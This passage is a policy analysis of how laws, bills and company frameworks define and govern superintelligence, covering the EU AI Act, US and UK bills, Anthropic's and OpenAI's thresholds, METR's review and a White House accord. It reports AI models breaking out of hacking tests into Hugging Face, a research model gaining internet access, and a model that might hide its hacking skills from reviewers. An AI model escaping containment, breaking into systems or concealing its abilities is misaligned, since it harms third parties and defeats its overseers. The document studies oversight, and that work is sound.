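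Lawmakers and legal experts were already discussing an amendment in September, according to MLex. This would be the cleanest solution. Lawmakers could leave Article 2(8) in place for ordinary research and add a short list of duties for the developers of the most capable models, such as isolating any test of hacking ability and promptly reporting an escape. They would not have to decide whether a test amounts to "putting into service", or rely on a recital for a rule that belongs in an article. But an amendment would take time, because the Commission cannot change the exemption by itself. The Parliament and the Council would have to agree on a new law while President Trump accuses the EU of "robbing" American technology companies.

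The Commission could also avoid the hardest question by building its case entirely on GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which would probably give it the best chance of winning. But a decision on those grounds would leave the legal status of the prototype, the more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, as uncertain as it was in July.

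## Bills on superintelligence and the problem of defining it

European lawmakers wrote the AI Act mainly with products in mind, which is partly why it is unclear whether the law covers an escaped prototype. A few bills in the United States and Britain instead regulate superintelligence by name. Their drafters had to define something that nobody has built, and President Trump has made the term even less clear by using it for AI in general. None of these bills has become law.

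### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests for advanced AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Testers would attack each system as skilled criminals might and give its developer a formal report on the risks they found. They would also help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent and, if that seemed likely, propose responses that might include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

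The bill covers anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. This includes anyone taking steps to start the training run, so the duties can apply before training begins. Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. The penalty for refusing is at least $1 million a day. If the hypothetical developer refused from 1 January until a launch on 1 September, it would owe at least $243 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

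The bill's ban on deployment starts much later, when a system leaves the developer's custody, and it applies only to developers that have not taken part or have withheld information. The bill would not stop the hypothetical developer's engineers from using the model in May, whatever the testers had found by then. It also sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done very badly in every test.

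The Energy Secretary would also need to know which models to ask about, but the bill does not expressly require developers to announce a training run. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would be exempt. The Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law.

The bill's definition of superintelligence has three parts, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. It must work autonomously and effectively for long periods on broad objectives. It must match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It must also potentially be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control. The second part is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so a system could meet the bill's definition without outperforming people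 at anything.

Like the EU's 2021 proposal, the bill defines AI as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives", so a system that set its own goals might not count as AI, and therefore might not count as superintelligence either.

These flaws would do little harm in this bill, because no duty or penalty depends on the definition. Testers would only use it to decide what to look for. The bill's very broad definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" would do little harm for the same reason. It includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which covers the break-in at Hugging Face but also a chatbot that wrote 150 words when its operator had asked for 100.

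### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use much of the same wording in a bill that includes prison sentences, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and an AI system needs to meet only one. The first is AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

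The threshold seems to have risen before the bill was introduced. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, likewise uses "exceeds" where the earlier summary used "match or exceed". Under the newer wording, the bill would no longer cover a system that only equaled human performance at everything.

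The bill bans superintelligence and also any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Of the six characteristics the bill lists, one is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

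| Part of the bill | What brings a system under it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Meeting either definition | Nobody may develop or deploy it |
| Ban on precursors | Displaying any one listed trait | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even internally |
| Pause | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more | Development stops until a new department has staff and rules |
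| Approval after the pause | Being an advanced AI system | The company needs a charter, a plan submitted before development, and approval before public release |

The new body would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers. According to the sponsors' summary, it would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

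The pause would be the first measure to affect the hypothetical developer, which could not start its January training run if the run needed 10²⁵ operations or more.

### Testing the definition on a current model

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a good test case because the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it above every other public model that month. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported that it scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

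A prosecutor would have a reasonable case under the wording of 3 September, because Fable matches or beats a paid professional on about two projects in five and the phrase "a broad range" does not require a majority. The introduced wording is harder to meet, because on this evidence Fable does not beat people in most domains. It falls short on nearly 59 percent of the projects, and some of its successes are presumably ties, which would not count as exceeding human performance.

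The reported definitions refer to human performance without specifying which humans, and other tests compare AI with different groups. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, uses puzzle environments that ordinary people can solve. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model scored 79 percent on the standard version. *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, compares AI with experts. On its eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 specialists. Opus has about half of Fable's score on the freelance index, so the weaker Claude model beats specialists at choosing experiments, while the stronger one fails some puzzles that ordinary people can solve.

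A court would also have to decide how reliable a model must be. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when a question counted only if they got it right on every repeated attempt and slight variation. A defence lawyer would cite the lower figure to argue that a model does not meet the legal definition.

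The disempowerment definition is even harder to test, because nobody could run a realistic test of whether a model can overpower humanity. Astra's ability to break into well-defended systems is relevant but is far short of that. Fable probably doesn't meet this definition, though "undermining" the US government, if the introduced text kept that phrase, could mean something much less drastic than conquest.

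None of this would help Anthropic much, because Fable very probably has a precursor trait. A court might question whether the speed-up METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the *TasteVal* result suggests that Claude models can already do part of a researcher's job, and the trait covers the capacity to automate research, whether or not anyone uses it. The bill would therefore ban today's leading public model even without a finding that it is superintelligent.

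### The objection that the bill would criminalise today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, made this complaint and cited the sponsors' own words as evidence. When they announced the bill in September, the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' account it would outlaw models that companies already sell. The magazine also objected that the bill punishes people for what a system could do, even if no harm has occurred, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

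When the bill came out, Casar had said that it would not pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. Neither a spam filter nor a program that looks for tumours in scans has any of the traits. His answer addresses the fear that the bill would ban AI in general, but not the narrower point about leading general-purpose models.

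The sponsors could accept that point. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Someone who believes this has little reason to exempt the models that prompted the worry. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill for similar reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

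This position is coherent, but it is a case for banning existing products, and the sponsors would have to justify taking them away from the people who use them. Putting "superintelligence" in a bill's title makes that loss easy to overlook. The ban on possession is also hard to reconcile with the plan to have officials supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. A company that discovers such an ability during testing has to keep the model long enough to study and fix it, so a workable law would need a clear exception for this.

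Some people who want stronger regulation also think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who proposed a federal AI agency to the Senate in 2023, wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country acting alone. The sponsors plan to seek international agreements and use export controls to deal with other countries. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

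### Casar's narrower proposal

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or RSI, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that such a bill would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, cites a CNBC report that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was also planning a bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

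Casar's version has no definition so far. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The bill's closest provision, the precursor trait about automating research, is much broader. It would apply to a publicly sold model that could do research, even if no laboratory allowed it to.

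### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the UK Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The long title of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers the "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligent systems, so its ban would apply before a system is released. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting precursors to superintelligence, and begin moving Britain toward leading talks on an international agreement.

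Sobel argues in an article for PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. In Sobel's view, it would resist shutdown, improve and copy itself, and be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. If that is right, a rule that applies from release would be useless, because the danger begins when the system exists. The argument depends heavily on the claim about today's methods, and people who regard control as an ordinary engineering problem reject that claim.

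The bill is very unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that few of these become law because Parliament gives them little time. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) adds in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures on risks to national security.

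### Three ways to define such systems

#### By general ability

A definition based on human performance has the advantage of applying however a developer built the system. It would cover both a giant language model and a collection of small programs, as long as the law counted the collection as one system. It also matches what most people mean by superintelligence.

But "most domains" depends on how someone divides human abilities into domains. Suppose a regulator lists ten, and a model beats people in six of them: algebra, geometry, programming, software testing, translation and summarising. If the regulator merges these six into mathematics, software and language, the same model beats people in three domains out of seven, which is no longer a majority. Neither list is obviously wrong. A law could avoid this problem by fixing the list, the tests and the human comparison group in advance,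 but developers might then train models to do badly on those tests, and the list would need regular updating.

Developers would also have trouble knowing whether they were about to commit a crime, because nobody can measure a model's general ability until at least part of its training is over. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. Fable scored 79 percent in November, which a company planning its next model in March could not have confidently predicted.

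#### By specific dangerous abilities

The precursor traits work this way, as does a separate amendment that ControlAI has promoted in Britain. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes a definition of superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system could meet this definition without outperforming people at harmless tasks such as writing poetry. The group thinks this could become the first definition of superintelligence in any law.

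Schuett similarly argued in 2019 that rules could target capabilities that may lead to AGI. Lawmakers can then list abilities that testers know how to look for, such as finding security flaws or running machine-learning experiments, instead of defining AGI. Developers can also sometimes remove a particular ability and keep the rest of the model, whereas they can comply with a ban on general ability only by building a less capable model.

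The drawback is that dangerous abilities are often ordinary abilities in a different setting. A programmer who is good at fixing security flaws also knows how to find them, and the same is true of a model. Broad wording makes this worse, because "deceiving humans" would cover a poker program that bluffs, and "could lead to" superintelligence might cover almost any advance in AI. The UK amendment is too narrow, because it requires three abilities together. Models have already escaped test environments, but it would be hard to show that one could "upend international stability" until it had done so.

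How much this matters depends on how the law uses the definition. Schuett's idea suits a duty to report or test, but it is a poor basis for a 20-year prison sentence. Loose definitions are acceptable in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill because they only guide research. Sanders and Casar attached much heavier consequences to wording that is hardly more precise.

#### By method of construction

A ban on recursive self-improvement regulates how a company builds its systems, as does the ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues proposed. Inspectors could check for self-improvement as it happens by looking at who approves experiments, which programs can start training runs, and how much computing power AI-directed research uses. They would not have to predict what the resulting model could do, and the public could keep using existing models for other work.

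Recursive self-improvement is hard to define because AI already helps to build better AI, to varying degrees. At the hypothetical developer, a model might correct engineers' code in May, write most of it in June, choose which experiments to run in July, and train its own successor in August with someone glancing at the results. The August work is recursive self-improvement by any reasonable definition. A ban broad enough to cover the May work would stop ordinary software development, but a developer could easily avoid a ban on only fully automated processes by having a person click "approve" once a day.

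California's SB 27 is more practical on this point, because an auditor can check both its waiting period and its limit on computing power. Neither requires a legal definition of when AI starts improving itself, although the state would have to decide which work counts as AI research.

A rule based on how a system is built can still miss a superintelligence that a company reaches through larger training runs and human ideas, with little help from AI. That seems less likely now that models contribute so much to their developers' research, but a lawmaker who cares mainly about the result would want a capability test as well. For the next few years, limits on automated research and mandatory tests for a short list of dangerous abilities would probably work better than any definition of superintelligence. Officials could enforce them without first settling what human-level performance means.

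### Present harms

A law that covered only superintelligence, without the precursor clause, would not address any harms from existing AI. Employers could keep using software that rejects older applicants, and fraudsters could keep cloning voices, since neither requires a system anywhere near human level. The precursor clause would not solve this, because it would remove the most capable models from the market but not small programs that screen job applications. Stopping the largest training runs might slow some harms that come from better models, such as more convincing scams, but it would not give people a right to appeal automated decisions.

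The Hawley and Blumenthal bill does provide for the study of some present harms. Its testers would collect data on how likely each system is to erode civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. But the tests would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill offers no remedy for people harmed by a model.

Sobel evidently wants more than a ban on superintelligence. On 14 September, six days after he presented his bill, a parliamentary committee he chairs called for a separate and much wider AI law. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the proposal, which includes a single AI regulator and protections covering a system's whole supply chain and life. Sobel said people should know when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them, and should be able to seek redress when something goes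 wrong.

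## Company capability thresholds and the 2026 White House Accord

Congress and the UK Parliament have not passed any of the bills on superintelligence, but some AI companies already have rules for models they have not built yet. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under both, a company's duties grow as a system passes set thresholds. The companies wrote these rules, apply them and can rewrite them. In September 2026 the White House endorsed this kind of self-regulation in an accord with six companies.

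### How a capability threshold works

A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. It chooses tests for that ability and decides which result would mean a model had reached the threshold. It also decides in advance which safeguards it would then need, such as isolating the model or limiting who can use it.

Companies test their models at intervals, so they can notice too late that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the hypothetical developer tests its model on 20 simulated networks and sets its threshold at 10 successful break-ins. The model breaks into 3 networks in March and 12 in May. It crossed the threshold between the two tests, and the company kept training it for weeks with safeguards meant for a weaker model. The developer could test more often, set a lower warning level, or add stronger safeguards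 as soon as it expects the model to cross the threshold.

OpenAI did the last of these for cybersecurity. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short Bloomberg item, reported that in December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, training models to respond safely to harmful requests and relying on several layers of safeguards. By the following August, its models had reached the more serious "Critical" level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of test environments across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. These safeguards apply long before release, which is an advantage over most laws. But OpenAI added them only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, which its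 earlier planning for high risk had not prevented.

A company's own thresholds can also cover models that the law misses. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. This framework depends on the compute thresholds in those laws, while OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework does not. A dangerous model trained with unusually little compute could therefore fall under the Preparedness Framework alone. However, California can fine a company for ignoring the framework it publishes under SB 53, and a promise that OpenAI makes only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce.

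### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
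- this is plausibly because AI is automating the research, and not because of more computing power or other inputs.

The threshold concerns the company's rate of progress, so it applies whether or not Anthropic has released the models behind that progress. Anthropic could cross it with a model that only its own engineers use.

Twice the rate of progress may sound modest, but Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it implies a much larger effect on researchers. The argument starts from a measure called effective compute:

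effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods

Suppose training compute and better methods each accounted for half of the earlier growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall growth to double. If methods accounted for two-thirds of the earlier growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

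Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, so if only the work speeds up, a 2- to 3-fold improvement requires it to speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, which pushes the figure towards 10. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

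If that is roughly right, the threshold gives a late warning, because by the time overall progress has visibly doubled, AI already lets researchers do in a day what used to take more than a week.

### METR's estimate

METR estimated that Anthropic's current rate of progress was about twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

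One of the main measurements was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is not real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

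METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. On a strict reading, both that figure and the 1.9 fall just short of the threshold. But the policy requires only that AI is *plausibly* the cause, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

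Anthropic was more cautious at first. In early November it told prospective investors in the S-1 filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. In an amended filing five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than what it had observed from current ones.

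METR thought this might have happened much earlier. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". Almost four months passed between 15 July and the amended filing, enough time for nearly eight months' worth of progress at twice the old speed.

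In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and question wording. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

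### Acting on an expectation

A trigger based on expectation gives a company time to prepare. Better security and monitoring can take months to build, and a company that waits for proof may have to run a dangerous model without them. The measurements may also never be clear enough to provide that proof. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and a company could spend a long time arguing about whether 1.9 is close enough to 2. The word "expect" allows the company to act while the figures are disputed.

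The weakness is that outsiders can't easily prove an expectation wrong. A company that wanted to postpone expensive safeguards could forecast slow progress. A company might also have a reason to forecast fast progress, since investors may take a warning that AI is accelerating research as good news for the business. Securities law discourages false statements in an S-1, but an honest forecast can still be badly mistaken.

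Anthropic could make its forecast more specific by publishing the probability that progress will reach twice the old rate by a certain date, along with its definition of the old rate. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with the result and judge how much to trust the next one. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk.

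According to Semafor, Anthropic's original policy required it to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and now allows itself more flexible responses, so meeting the research threshold does not automatically stop a training run.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's internal safeguards. Anthropic reviews a model before deploying it internally and monitors how staff use it. It also monitors models during training and testing, runs them in isolated environments, reviews code changes, and uses classifiers (programs that screen a model's activity) to block some actions. Separate security measures protect the weights. These safeguards are sensible protections before release against a model that misbehaves while doing research. But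 although Anthropic has met its own threshold, no outside body can order it to strengthen them on that basis.

### Who checks the company

METR can examine Anthropic's claims only because Anthropic gives it access. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. In October, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, under which it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

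Redactions can make a report hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment, but METR could still share its overall judgement of the risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR finds difficult.

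Anthropic's worry that the evidence would help other developers is a good reason not to publish it, but a poor reason to withhold it from a public inspector who is legally bound to keep it secret. Unlike METR, such an inspector could also insist on seeing documents that a company would rather not share.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage of use

A company can also tie its checks to how widely people use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The hypothetical developer would hold the first review before its engineers began using the model in May and the second before the September launch.

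This approach doesn't depend on a test detecting a dangerous ability. A model that hid its hacking skills would still be reviewed before it got access to the company's code. The first review also comes earlier than in California and New York, where a large developer can wait until internal use becomes "extensive". But the company still has to decide when research ends and staff use begins, which is unclear when an engineer tries a research model on a real bug.

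These reviews also do not address accidents during research. In one such accident, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, which led the company to stop training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. When work resumed, OpenAI ran frontier training without live internet access and had its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can now stop model output from a training or test job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

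The September pause was the second in about a month. It shows that a leading company will sometimes interrupt valuable work without a regulator's order, though OpenAI also decided when to resume.

There is evidence that OpenAI's judgement has failed under pressure. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed that executives had asked for faster testing and that the appropriate security checks did not take place. A formal review makes such checks harder to skip, as long as the reviewers have the authority to say no to executives.

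### The White House Accord

The Times published its story on 29 September 2026, the day President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Later White House statements name SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection had joined the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

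The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems;
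- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The monitoring applies "during training and deployment", so the accord covers unreleased models. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents that occurred during testing. If the hypothetical developer had signed, it would have had to monitor its model from January and prevent it from breaking into systems during a test in March. In this respect the accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which required red-teaming only for major public releases.

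The September text set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has to do.

| Due by | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models; a contract with an outside auditor; a public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
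| 31 January 2027 | Company standards that set a minimum for those controls; if possible, a meeting at which independent board members check compliance |

The dates for these stages are the same whatever a company's models can do. Anthropic has the same month to write its standards as Nvidia, although Anthropic has announced that AI is accelerating its research. The order is also a little odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the companies need any standards for them to check. As Stan notes, the auditors have no date by which to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

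The standards are internal, so each company could set them low and pass its own audit. The accord also provides for regular meetings between the companies, which might gradually produce common standards, but the companies could still agree on weak ones.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Duball reported that officials had announced no way of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn a lot about a company's models if it gives them access, and the accord relies on external auditors being able to do so. Trump, however, argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

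The text leaves open whether the commitments will later become law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Developers may be held liable even without new legislation from Congress. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under an existing law on computer access, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't escape responsibility on the grounds that its models acted autonomously.

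### "Super intelligence" as the official name for AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. Laws that apply to artificial intelligence therefore still cover the same systems.

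The accord's title therefore misleads anyone who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence. Its commitments concern the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, whether or not those models outperform people. Under the order, an agency would also use the new name for a program that sorts its mail. Courts would apply the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill, but voters and legislators could easily mistake its ban on superintelligence for a ban on everything the government now calls superintelligence.

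### Flexible rules that companies can rewrite

The best argument for letting companies write the thresholds is that they can quickly correct a bad one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological advances had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The EU's compute threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ operations while training methods have improved, and only the legislature can change California's threshold of 10²⁶. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its threshold for automated research between two risk reports in 2026.

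Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years, according to its published version history and version 3.4. Some of these changes may well be improvements. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but that version also removed the pledge to pause.

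The company defends that change partly by pointing to competition. Semafor reports that one executive told Time it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a cautious company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful company may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

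This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it is also a reason not to rely on such promises. A company faces the most pressure to rewrite a threshold when it is about to reach it and the safeguards would be most burdensome, which is also when the threshold matters most. If a company weakens a commitment because its competitors have not made it, a law that binds all of them would remove that reason.

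OpenAI's experience shows that companies also rewrite their rules to make them stricter. In August 2026, it was preparing a new framework while it paused training and tightened its security. A ban on changes would have been harmful in that case. A better rule might let a company strengthen a safeguard immediately but require notice and an outside reviewer's opinion before it weakened one. The old threshold could still apply to any model already in training. The company could still design better tests, but it could no longer move a threshold soon after meeting it.

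## What each scope leaves uncovered and how layered and staged rules work

Anthropic can rewrite its thresholds within months, but they apply even to models that only its staff use. China's Interim Measures bind every provider of a service to the public and don't apply to models used only internally. Applying each regime to the same six hypothetical systems makes such differences easier to compare.

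One large developer makes four of the systems. It earns more than $500 million a year, has offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris, sells its products in China and the West, and has signed every voluntary agreement.

- The image generator is a startup's small public app. Its model took 10²² operations to train, and people use it to make sexual images of others without their consent.
- The chatbot is the large developer's main product. It runs on a frontier model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train.
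- The staff-only model took just as much compute. For six months only the developer's engineers use it, partly to write code for its successor.
- The escaped prototype is the same size, and the developer has only ever tested it. During a hacking test it breaks out and copies another company's records. Nobody is hurt.
- The assembled agent comes from a small business that connected three companies' models, each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The business sells it to the public as an assistant that books and buys things.
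- The human-level system matches people at most cognitive tasks but took only 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The large developer has put it on sale.

"Covered" means at least one duty, however weak, applies to the situation. "Disputed" means the answer depends on untested wording or on facts that vary between companies.

| Regime | Image generator | Chatbot | Staff-only model | Escaped prototype | Assembled agent | Human-level system |
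|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures (law) | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act (law) | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Covered |
| California's SB 53 (law) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered |
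| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed bill) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered |
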